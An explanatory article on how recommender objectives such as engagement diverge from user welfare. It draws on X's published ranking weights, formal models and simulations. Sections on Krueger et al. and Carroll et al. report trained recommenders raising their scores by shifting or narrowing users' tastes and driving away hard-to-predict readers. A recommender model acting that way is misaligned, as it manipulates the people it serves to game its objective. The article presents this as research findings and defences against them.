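# Recommender Objectives and User Welfare: How Experiments Measure the Gap

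## What recommender systems optimise and what users may want instead

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content or products for each user. Amazon ran the first widely known one in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and the large social networks adopted them during the 2010s. Recommender systems now fill the feeds of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, and choose the films on a Netflix home page. Each system has an objective, which is the quantity its builders set it to maximise. On most social platforms the objective is some form of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent.

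User welfare is how well off a user is. It differs from what a recommender system optimises, and platforms have no direct record of it. Researchers have tried to measure the gap between the two using simulations, laboratory studies and experiments on real feeds. Their results depend a good deal on how each study defines welfare.

### How a feed is made

X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published the code of its "For You" feed and a description of each stage. The software first gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, along with posts by strangers. To find the strangers' posts, it represents the user and every post as lists of numbers learned from past engagement, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. Platforms need this gathering step because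 scoring everything would take too long. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts the usual shortlist at a few hundred items.

Next, a model predicts how the user would react to each candidate. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, following its author, tapping "not interested" and reporting it. The predictions rest mostly on how people with similar histories reacted to similar posts. The Knight essay roughly estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a history of more than half a million videos watched or skipped.

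The software then turns the predictions into one number per post:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Finally, it makes some adjustments and sorts the posts by score. For instance, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author so that no single author fills the screen.

A company chooses weights that set how much each kind of reaction counts in its ranking formula. Twitter's release of its formula in 2023 was the first by any major platform, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* X published a much fuller set of parameters on 13 August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today listed the main weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, about 20 for copying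 the post's link, and −234 for a report. It described them as points per action, which is misleading because each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take the action.

Suppose any of three posts could appear at the top of one person's feed, and the model has predicted three reactions to each.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of copying the link | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 10, 1 | Score with X's August weights 0.5, 5, 20 |
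|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | **0.32** | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A provocative political claim | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 | **1.05** | 0.53 |
| A guide to mending a tap | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.23 | **0.70** |

Each post ranks first under one of the three weightings, even though the predictions about the user are the same in all three. Negative weights can change the ranking just as much. If the model also predicts a 0.2% chance that the user will report the political claim, the post's score under X's August weights drops by 0.47, and it falls from second place to last.

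Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight would not change it. Companies also change the weights often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, recorded five successive values for "not interested" between August and early December 2026, running from −43.2 to −55.72. Over the same period, X raised the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty shrank from about 86 likes to about 79 even though its raw value grew.

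Companies want advertising revenue and users who come back, and some also have civic goals. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that none of these aims helps software choose a post for one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to trace that choice to its effects months later. Engagement can be measured immediately for every post, so platforms use it as a proxy for those aims. In 2023, Facebook used a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, YouTube used expected watch time, and TikTok apparently used a blend of likes, comments and play time.

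### Behaviour, preference and well-being

"What the user wants" can mean several things, and these can diverge in an ordinary evening. Suppose Marta opens a video app at nine o'clock. She watches a comedy sketch and laughs. She skims a video on laying kitchen tiles because her kitchen is half finished, then opens a Portuguese lesson but leaves after two minutes. Then a dashcam clip of two drivers shouting at each other begins, followed by another. She goes to bed at half past midnight, after watching thirty-one of these clips.

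Her *behaviour* is what she did, which was to spend nearly all her viewing time on dashcam clips. If we infer from this that she wants dashcam clips, we have inferred what economists call a revealed preference. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter's ranking, explicitly equates engagement with users' revealed preferences and compares these with what users say they want.

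Marta's *stated preference* is what she says she wants. If the app had asked her which videos she would like more of, she would have said tiling.

Her *ideal preference* is what she says she would like to want or choose, as opposed to what she usually chooses. For Marta this is the Portuguese lesson. She does not feel like a lesson at nine in the evening, but she would like to be someone who did. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argue that recommender systems could serve people's "better selves", and they give the example of a working energy-saving recommender. It ranks measures by difficulty, from switching off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and suggests ones the user can manage, with harder ones as later goals.

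*Momentary feeling* is how she felt while watching. She was happiest during the sketch and tense through most of the dashcam clips. *Longer-term well-being* is how her life goes over weeks and months. The sleep she lost probably matters more to it than any of the videos, so the best choice for it after half past ten may have been to recommend nothing.

Each of the five would put something different at the top of Marta's screen. None of them is a clean measure of welfare. People flatter themselves in surveys, and an ideal preference may be little more than an idea of what a respectable person would choose. Feelings fade before anyone asks about them. Well-being over months has so many causes that one app's effect is hard to isolate. A feed can therefore serve people well by one of these measures and badly by another, so a study's conclusion can depend heavily on which one the researchers used.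 Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, similarly argues for keeping behaviour, preference and value separate, because treating them as interchangeable confuses engagement with welfare.

Lerman also argues that a system trained to predict behaviour will mostly learn people's fast, automatic reactions, which psychologists often distinguish from slow, deliberate judgement. The fast reactions are more frequent and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. This argument draws on existing psychology, and Lerman adds no new data. If the argument is right, we should expect recommendations like the dashcam clips from a model that has learned to predict behaviour well.

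### What counts as misalignment

Misalignment is a difference between the objective and user welfare that changes which items rank highly. For example, watch time and learning are different quantities. But if the videos people watch longest also teach them the most, sorting a feed by watch time gives the same order as sorting it by learning, and there is no misalignment.

Poor prediction is a separate and common problem. According to the Knight essay, users in 2023 engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts that most platforms recommended to them, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. If a recommender keeps showing football to someone who hates it, its predictions are wrong, and more data should fix them. More data would not help Marta, because the model correctly predicted that she would watch the dashcam clips.

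Until 2012, for example, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread across the site. Because people did click on those thumbnails, predicting clicks more accurately would have promoted them further. YouTube responded by changing the objective to watch time. Advertisements featuring earwax or toenail fungus survive for a related reason. So few people click on any advertisement that a disgusting one can succeed if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the click rate doesn't measure the revulsion of the other 999.

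Users can find it hard to tell the two problems apart, since "my feed is full of rubbish" is a fair complaint about either. One sign of misalignment is a feed that departs from what people care about in a consistent direction. For example, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which X's ranking favoured posts that clashed with users' values.

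Harm to other people is separate from harm to the user. If a man enjoys a false rumour about his neighbour, approves of his own enjoyment and sleeps soundly afterwards, his feed has served him well by all five measures but harmed his neighbour. Lerman's broader term "functional misalignment" includes collective harms such as political polarisation and hostility between groups. There are good reasons to care about those outcomes, but they need their own evidence, because a ranking rule could make a society angrier while pleasing each of its users, or make users miserable in ways that nobody else notices. One post can do both kinds of harm, and a study of hostility towards political opponents measures an outcome that partly concerns the user and partly concerns everyone else.

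### The case for trusting choices

Many economists and engineers would say that Marta simply wanted to watch dashcam clips. She spent three hours watching them, whereas telling a survey that she prefers tiling takes no effort and sounds better. On this view, people's choices are the best evidence of what they want, and a platform that overrides those choices in favour of a supposedly better self is being paternalistic. Industry experience gives the view some support. Ekstrand and Willemsen, who reject it as a general rule, quote Xavier Amatriain's judgement, based on his work at Netflix and elsewhere, that behavioural signals "almost always" beat explicit ratings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "better" is usually measured by how users respond, which is also behaviour.

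People often regret their choices, and logs of their behaviour don't show which ones they regret. Neil Hunt of Netflix told an industry audience in 2014 that the company's key measure was whether people were watching, and that it could not distinguish a subscriber who got value from the service from one who was addicted to it. Ekstrand and Willemsen describe two possibilities when a user says one thing and does another. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case following their behaviour will produce good recommendations. Or the user may be unhappy with the behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on it will entrench the habit.

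Choices also depend on what is on offer. People pay more attention to items that the system ranks near the top of a feed, and they may watch something only because the alternatives were worse. A click is therefore evidence of what someone prefers among the items on the screen, but much weaker evidence of how they want to spend their time.

Defenders of revealed preference can fairly object to relying on surveys of regret alone. If Marta resolves at breakfast to do better and then does the same thing again that evening, her resolution starts to look like weak evidence of what she wants, and it isn't obvious that her preference at breakfast should count for more than her preference at eleven at night. The objection has less force when people act on their regret, for instance by giving something up to limit their own later use, and experiments on cutting back have found signs of such overuse.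 Theorists have also built formal models in which one person holds two conflicting preferences and behaviour follows only one of them.

The platforms do not take all behaviour at face value either. In 2018 Facebook manually added a preference for posts from friends and family to its formula, even where predicted engagement was lower. X now labels posts that appear to fish for replies and says it does not count predicted replies when ranking them, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule was live. The "not interested" button is a small survey question, and X weights the answer far more heavily than a like. Behaviour is still strong evidence, as the objection holds, and usually the most plentiful. Whether it is the best evidence in a given case depends on which of Ekstrand and Willemsen's two possibilities holds, which behaviour alone cannot show.

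### How an experiment can test for a gap

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives which feed, so in a large enough study the groups differ on average only in their feeds. Comparing people who like their feeds with people who have abandoned them would prove little, because those groups probably differed to begin with. The control group keeps its existing feed or receives some other baseline, and it shows what would have happened without the change.

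Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. If well-being scores have an SD of 20 points and a new feed raises the average by 2, the effect is 0.1 SD, which would move a person from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 54th percentile. Researchers pre-register a study by putting their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis on record before they see the results. Without pre-registration, a team that measured twenty outcomes could report only the one that happened to change.

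## Models and simulations in which more engagement means less welfare

Researchers can't look up a real user's welfare, but they can define it for imaginary users. In a formal model, they specify what these users value and how they behave, then work out what happens when a platform maximises engagement. A simulation does this on a computer, round by round, which helps when the equations are too hard to solve. Both methods can show which assumptions about people are enough to create a gap between engagement and welfare, and several quite different ones are. Neither method can show that YouTube or TikTok harms anyone.

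### A user with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has nearly emptied. The guest may love crisps, or may have kept reaching for one more and would be relieved to see the bowl moved across the room. The host can't tell which is true from how much the guest has eaten.

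Their model gives each user two decision processes. An impulsive one reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective one looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. The model calculates a user's utility, its term for welfare, entirely from the reflective process.

1. The reflective process opens the app only if it expects the whole visit, including the part it will not control, to beat the alternative.
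2. The user views an item. While the reflective process is still interested, each item brings it an average value of *v*. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
3. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the reflective process wants to continue. Otherwise it has had enough, and later items bring it nothing.
4. Each item also has a probability *p* of appealing to impulse. If it does, the user moves straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If it does not, the reflective process takes over, and leaves if it has had enough.

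Kleinberg and colleagues call *q* the span of the content and *p* its "moreishness", after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

The formulas follow from splitting the session in two. The reflective process stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, which is five items if *q* is 0.8, and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, impulse alone keeps the user watching for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of these costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding the two phases gives:

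expected engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Engagement here means the number of items in a session. Moreishness increases engagement and reduces utility. If utility would be negative, the user stays away, and both engagement and utility are zero.

Suppose Marta, who wanted tiling videos but watched dashcam clips, gets a feed with only one or the other. The numbers below are invented, with *W* set to 1.

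| Feed | Value v | Span q | Moreishness p | Expected engagement | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling videos | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 | 10 − 0.25 = **9.75** |
| Dashcam clips | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4 + 3 = **7** | 4 − 3 = 1 |

A platform that compared session lengths would choose the dashcam clips because the user watches them for a third longer, even though she gets about a tenth of the benefit.

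If the platform keeps finding more gripping clips, her utility falls as she watches more. At a moreishness of 0.78, she watches about 7.5 clips per visit and her utility drops below 0.5. At 0.8, she watches eight and her utility is zero. At 0.81, a visit would leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app and engagement falls to zero. Every change before that would have looked like an improvement on the platform's charts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing that varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. They offer this as an explanation for why some people use a platform heavily and then quit it "cold turkey".

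The gap arises in the model even though the platform aims to make its users as happy as possible, because it can observe only what they do. Profit motives might widen the gap, but removing them would not close it.

The argument depends on which of a user's preferences count toward welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective process's preferences as the person's actual preferences, so any pleasure Marta's impulsive side takes in the twentieth clip adds nothing to her welfare. Someone who trusts people's choices as evidence of what is good for them would reject that assumption, and the algebra can't settle the disagreement because it takes the assumption as given.

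The model also cannot describe a platform that leaves users worse off on average than having no platform at all, because the reflective process foresees the whole session and can refuse it. The model can explain why an app does people less good than it could, but not why they would be better off without it. That would require another cause, such as a habit that grows with use or a mistaken forecast of how a session will go. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that their model leaves out habit formation.

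### When maximising engagement is safe

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content gives users less than the best available content, the engaging content must be more moreish, have a longer span and a lower value, or both. The second case can occur even when users are not impulsive at all. For example, a single clear video on mending a tap might have a value of 5 and a span of 0.5, so that viewers watch two videos on average and gain 8. A padded series on the same repair might have a value of 1.5 and a span of 0.8. Viewers would watch five videos on average, because it takes them longer to find out what they came for, and gain 2.5.

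The opposite result is just as important. If none of the available content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility. Kleinberg and colleagues put a bound on the loss. Suppose moreishness never exceeds *a*, and the value of every kind of content lies within *b* of some figure *V*. The user then loses at most:

2b × (session length under the best content) + a(V + b)/(1 − a)

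If *a* and *b* are both 0.05, *V* is 3, *W* is 1 and the best content holds people for five items, the loss is at most about 0.66 out of a utility of roughly 10, so engineers on such a platform are right to trust engagement.

In an intermediate case, content is more gripping partly because it is better. Suppose the span is 0.5, and value rises from 3 to 4 as moreishness rises from 0 to 1. Utility rises from 4 at zero moreishness to 4.17 at 0.29, then falls to zero at about 0.85. Over the full range from 0 to 0.85, the average session lengthens from 2 items to 7.7. A platform that kept lengthening sessions could therefore make users better off at first and later eliminate all of the benefit.

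Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out where it stands:

- It can survey people after their sessions. If moreishness exceeds span, satisfaction must eventually fall as sessions get longer. If span exceeds moreishness, it must eventually rise.
- It can insert suggested breaks. A break hardly affects someone who still wants to watch, but it gives the reflective process a chance to leave if impulse alone was holding the user there. A large drop in viewing after breaks is therefore a sign of moreish content.
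- It can count visitors as well as minutes. Longer sessions among fewer people suggest that the content has become more moreish and less worthwhile.

They also suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend and comparing the answers with how much they actually spend. Minimising that difference would be a poor goal, however, because people who never open the app have no regretted use.

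### Misalignment without inner conflict

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) finds a gap between engagement and welfare even when users have no self-control problem. The users in its model know what they like and always choose the best option offered. The gap comes from differences between users.

In each round, the platform shows a user two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items have the same positive value for everyone. Niche items have a high value, (1 − *f*)/*f*, for a small fraction *f* of users and a slightly negative value, −1, for the rest, so their average value across all users is zero. Each option also gets a random boost or penalty each round, so people do not always choose the same way. Engagement records whether the user took anything. Utility is the value of whatever the user chose, including the choice to take neither.

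Suppose one user in twenty is a fan of a niche item, which is worth 19 to that user, while a popular item is worth 1 to everyone. If the platform shows two popular items, each user takes something 84% of the time, and average utility is 1.86. If it replaces one of them with the niche item, the fan takes something almost every time, and the fan's utility rises to about 19. The other nineteen users now see only one item they are likely to want, so they take something 76% of the time and their utility falls to 1.41. Across all twenty users, engagement falls from 84% to 77%, while average utility rises from 1.86 to 2.29.

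Every click counts the same, however much the user gains from it. The fan could not click much more often, so the engagement figures barely reflect the fan's delight, but they do reflect the mild disappointment of the other nineteen. A platform that maximises only this round's clicks will show popular items to everyone and never find out who the fans are. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, showing only popular items maximises engagement even for a platform that plans ahead. How rare they need to be depends on how much weight the platform gives to the future.

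The proposed remedy is to begin by showing one popular item and one niche item. After each choice, the platform updates its estimate of the probability that the user is a fan. Once the estimate falls below its starting level, the platform switches to two popular items. For most people that happens after a single round, because a user who is not a fan picks the niche item only 9% of the time. The method uses only the user's choices and does not measure utility.

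The loss from the remedy depends on the discount factor, the weight the platform gives to each round relative to the one before. With a factor of 0, only the present counts, and with a factor near 1, the distant future matters almost as much as today. The figures below compare the remedy with a feed of only popular items.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
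| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The cost shrinks because the platform pays it mostly in the first round, whereas fans benefit in every round afterwards.

These numbers describe a limiting case in which the share of users who are fans approaches zero and each fan's enjoyment grows without limit to compensate. Nearly all of the 53% therefore goes to very few people, and the typical user loses a little in the first round. Whether this leaves users as a group much better off depends on how far it makes sense to add up utility across people.

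The conflict with engagement also weakens when fans are more common. By the same formulas, with a discount factor of 0.99, the popular-only feed gets more engagement than the remedy only if there are fewer than about six fans per thousand users. Above that level, finding the fans also increases clicks over the long run, so a patient platform would look for them even if it didn't care about welfare. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about impatient platforms than about patient ones.

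Besbes and colleagues also tested a simpler rule for platforms that do not know how tastes vary. It mixes popular and niche items for a fixed number of rounds, then shows each user whichever type they chose more often. When few users liked niche items and the platform was patient, this rule also reduced engagement slightly and increased utility by a large amount.

Users in this model always choose the best item on the screen, so their choices reliably reveal what they prefer among the items shown. Counting those choices still gives the platform a misleading measure of how well it serves people. Someone can therefore fully accept revealed preference and still object to maximising engagement.

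### Working backwards from behaviour

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) name the general difficulty in *The Inversion Problem*. Many algorithms predict behaviour, but the people who build them want to know about a mental state, such as a preference or a considered judgement. Someone therefore has to invert the process, inferring what a person had in mind from what they did.

*The Inversion Problem* gives the example of a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and keeps the kitchen stocked. The paper assumes that the maker sells pantries like any other appliance, so it has no reason to push one food over another. Even so, a pantry that predicted eating perfectly would keep restocking biscuits for someone trying to give them up. The paper describes the same problem outside consumer products, in software that automates a radiologist's work. Such software learns to predict the diagnoses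 that doctors make in the moment, but a hospital would rather have their reflective judgement. Doctors get tired and make systematic errors, which a very accurate predictor would reproduce.

In the two-minds model, two feeds can produce the same engagement but very different utility. Span and moreishness are interchangeable in the model's formula for engagement, since *p*/(1 − *p*) equals 1/(1 − *p*) − 1. Consider two feeds whose items have a value of 5, with *W* again set to 1. One has a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.2, and the other has these two numbers swapped. Both feeds hold users for 5.25 items on average and produce the same mix of short and long sessions, yet the user's utility is 19.75 with the first feed and 1 with the second. A platform could not tell the feeds apart from session lengths, however many sessions it recorded. It would need other evidence, such as survey answers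 or people's reactions to a suggested break.

Lerman builds on the inversion problem and proposes three mechanisms that produce misalignment. The first is the bias towards people's fast, automatic reactions. The second is feedback. The system is trained on people's behaviour and determines what they see, which affects how they behave next, so small early differences can grow into large ones. The third is the combined effect of millions of people using such systems, which Lerman connects with political hostility, mistaken beliefs about what other people think, and the prominence of extreme views.

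Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment to show that feedback can do damage even without personalisation. The experiment asked real listeners to rate songs by unknown artists, on a site that ranked the songs by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones did varied between otherwise identical copies of the site. A song's quality, which the researchers measured in a control group, was a poor predictor of its popularity. Downloads reflected a song's position on the page as much as whether people liked it.

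Lerman's framework is a conceptual argument that traces polarisation, adolescent distress and eating disorders to one structure, though Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute the causal effect of social media on mental health. The two-minds model fits the framework's first mechanism well. The model with niche fans fits it less well, because those fans lose out even though nobody in that model acts on impulse.

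Lerman argues that collecting more behavioural data will not close the gap between engagement and welfare. That is correct for the two feeds with identical sessions, but wrong for the niche fans. The platform can identify them from a few rounds of the right behavioural data if it is willing to show people things they will probably not choose.

### Recommenders that change what people want

In the models so far, people's tastes are fixed. If a feed can change those tastes, the recommender can also get a high score by making its users easier to predict or please.

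Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training leads software to raise its score by changing its audience. For example, a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions, but also by changing what readers like or driving away those who are hard to predict. They call such changes to the audience "auto-induced distributional shift". An incentive to cause this shift exists whenever it would raise the score. The incentive stays hidden if the training method gives the software no way to learn to act on it, for example because training responds only to the immediate result of each recommendation.

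Krueger and colleagues tested whether changing the training method could bring out the behaviour while the score stayed the same. They looked mainly at population-based training, a technique for tuning software in which engineers train many copies of a program side by side. Periodically, they replace the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth and make small random changes to the settings. Even if each copy learns only from its latest result, this selection favours copies whose earlier actions happened to make later success easier.

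One of their tests uses a very small game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one. Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program that learns only from immediate rewards should therefore defect, and under ordinary training nearly all programs did. With population-based training and a large population, programs often cooperated, which means that training had favored a choice whose benefit came only later.

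Krueger and colleagues then simulated a simple news site. Readers of several types arrive one at a time, the recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on an article. In the simulation, readers become more interested in whatever topic they see at the top, and types of reader who like the top article return more often than those who don't. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 matching trials without it.

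Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, and it also changed the audience faster and moved readers' interests further from where they started. In a typical run, only one type of reader remained after a few hundred rounds. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders from population-based training had changed their readers more than equally accurate ones from ordinary training. Below 60%, they had changed them less, so only fairly capable recommenders seemed to benefit from changing the audience.

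Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that no program stayed to benefit from changes it had caused. The rotation worked in the small tests but not on the toy news site.

The site's rules guaranteed that recommendations would change readers, so the experiment is not evidence that real feeds do. It does show that the choice of training method can affect how much a system changes its audience, even when the objective stays the same. The experiment also did not measure welfare, and a reader whose interests have narrowed might be perfectly content.

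### A simulation in detail

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) considered whether such a reader has lost anything. They simulated users whose tastes change and compared recommenders with different objectives.

The simulation represents each user's taste as a direction on a circle, like a compass bearing. Each item also has a direction, and users engage more with items whose directions are closer to their tastes. All users start with tastes near 130 degrees. In each round, the recommender offers a selection of items, and the user is more likely to pick closer matches.

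The user's taste then shifts according to a rule that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users move towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, but give some weight to their existing tastes. Someone whose feed is full of football, for example, may become a football fan because the feed would satisfy that taste.

The simulation also contains two regions, around 80 and 270 degrees, where users choose less randomly. A recommender can get more engagement from users who choose predictably, so it has an incentive to move users into these regions. Carroll and colleagues included the regions deliberately, to test which recommenders would do this.

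Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders with three main objectives. A myopic recommender maximises engagement in the current round. A long-horizon recommender uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to maximise total engagement over many rounds. A penalised long-horizon recommender maximises the sum of three equally weighted scores: ordinary engagement, how well the chosen items would have suited the user's initial tastes, and how well they would have suited the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed. They call changes in taste under a random feed "natural" shifts, and use them as a rough stand-in for life without a recommender.

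The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated user histories.

| Recommender | Engagement, by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | **6.21** | **4.57** |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by moving users into one small region of the circle. Users liked the recommended items when judged by their final tastes, but the same items had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, though less strongly, so a system that looks only one step ahead can still change users' tastes.

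The penalty largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, which seems to understate it. The penalised recommender produced about 8% less engagement than the myopic one and about 30% less than the unpenalised long-horizon one. A company already using long-horizon training would notice a 30% loss.

Deciding which tastes should count is harder. If a feed gradually leads someone with no interest in opera to love it, the change counts as a loss when scored by their initial tastes. Carroll and colleagues agree that a recommender should not keep people's tastes fixed, so they added a comparison with a random feed. But a random feed is not neutral either, because it exposes people to whatever is common in the catalogue, and their tastes may shift towards that. The researchers treat a large departure from either baseline as a reason to investigate,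 and they accept that their penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

### What simulated users can and cannot settle

A simulation can run the same person's evening twice, once with recommendations and once without, which no real experiment can do. A randomised trial can estimate the average effect of a feed, but usually not which individuals the feed hurt.

In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulated 250 residents of an imaginary city choosing where to go after work, with options such as cafés, gyms and parks. They defined the utility of a trip as the resident's enjoyment of the place minus the cost of driving there. Conventional recommenders learned from the residents' feedback for 59 simulated days, and the researchers measured the results on the sixtieth.

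Recommendations raised the average utility of a trip from 0.052 to 0.089, but 39.7% of the residents did worse than they had in the run without recommendations, almost as many as the 43.8% who did better. A trial that reported only the average would have shown a small benefit. Even that benefit is uncertain, because the average with recommendations varied between repeat runs by more than the gain.

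Some of the harm had causes other than a poor objective. Uğurel and Yabe tested an ideal recommender that had exact information on every resident's tastes, and it still left 27.8% of them worse off. It did not account for congestion or for where each resident would otherwise have gone. A more practical rule filtered out suggestions that residents were likely to regret, and made no suggestion if nothing suitable remained. It raised average utility to 0.242, closing about half of the gap between the conventional recommenders and the ideal one, and cut the share of residents who were worse off to 31.3%.

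In a model or simulation, researchers know users' utility because they define it themselves. In the work described here, welfare means the gain to the user's reflective side, the value of the best available option, the match with some earlier set of tastes, or enjoyment minus travel costs. The definition can change the result, as in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, where the long-horizon recommender is the best of the three by users' current tastes and the worst by their initial ones. Some laboratory experiments measure what actual people prefer, which leaves part of the decision about what counts as welfare to the users.

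The assumed rules of behaviour matter as much. Krueger and colleagues found that their results held only if the mix of readers changed faster than each reader's interests did. In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) found that engagement-maximising recommenders generally left a toy society worse off than recommenders with better objectives did, though not always. Simulations like these can prove that a mechanism is possible and show what it depends on, but estimating how common it is requires measuring quantities such as how much watching real videos makes people want to watch more.

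Simulated users can also be used to test methods that a platform might use on real ones. A real platform can record what it showed people and what they chose, but not their tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second model on only that kind of record from their simulated users, and used it to estimate how tastes would shift under recommenders that were not in its training data. Because they knew the simulated users' true tastes, they could check the estimates.

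The model ranked the recommenders correctly. When the researchers used it in place of the simulated users to train a new penalised recommender, the result was nearly as good as when they trained on the simulated users themselves. But the model overestimated the value of the long-horizon recommender's choices, judged by users' initial tastes, at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. It underestimated the penalised recommender's value at 5.57, when the true figure was 6.21. A platform that relied on these estimates would have picked the right system, but would also have believed that the long-horizon recommender, the most manipulative one, was somewhat good for its users.

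## Why live platforms conceal the effects of misalignment

Unlike Carroll and colleagues, researchers who study a live platform can't check their estimates against users' true tastes. They also have to work out what the feed caused while users, the software and content creators all keep reacting to one another.

### Logs without welfare

A platform's logs record Marta's dashcam clips but not her tension or lost sleep. The two-minds model shows why more records of the same kind might not help.

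Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back over months, is probably the most informative behaviour in the logs. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that in experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently had much higher long-run retention and spent more time on the platform than users with chronological feeds. That counts in favour of engagement-based ranking, because in the two-minds model people stop visiting a feed that reliably wastes their time. But people may also return out of habit or because their friends are there, and a feed good enough to bring them back can still be much worse than the best one the platform could offer.

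A study of welfare therefore needs a measure from outside the logs. Researchers can survey people, track their sleep, or find out how much money they would accept to give up the app. But a survey inside the app misses everyone who has already quit.

### People choose their feeds

Researchers can compare the well-being of heavy and light users without a platform's cooperation, but the two groups may differ for reasons other than the app. Suppose an app has no effect on anyone. Half the population is lonely and scores 50 on a well-being scale, and the other half scores 70. If 80% of the lonely people and 20% of the others use the app heavily, heavy users average 54 and light users 66, a 12-point gap that the app did not cause. If the app instead raised every heavy user's score by 5 points, heavy users would still average 7 points lower, and the comparison would make a helpful app look harmful.

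The same problem affects studies of what people watch. Someone who has watched many extremist videos may have followed recommendations to them or sought them out. Media Bias Detector's *Examining Media Coverage of Misinformation* cites research by Hosseinmardi and Watts that attributes such viewing mainly to user choice, and a later study in which only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations pointed to extremist channels. These findings weaken the simple claim that the algorithm radicalises its users, but they do not fully separate choice from recommendation, because what people choose today may partly reflect what a feed showed them last year.

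Following the same people over time removes some of the confounding, because education and temperament stay much the same from month to month and so can't distort a comparison within one person. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined two large panel surveys of Americans with records of their online activity, and separated differences between people from changes within each person. It found that using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

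This method can still give the wrong answer when something else changes at the same time as use. A man who loses his job, for example, may scroll more and feel worse in the same month. Random assignment deals with both problems, but it only works if people stick to the feed they were given, and those who volunteer for the study may not resemble those who don't.

### An objective that keeps moving

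X changed its penalty for "not interested" several times between August and December 2026, so studies of its feed a month apart may describe different objectives. Most platforms don't publish their weights, and outsiders may learn of a change only afterwards. For example, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that a prominent Facebook experiment did not account for emergency changes the company made to its feed after the 2020 US election.

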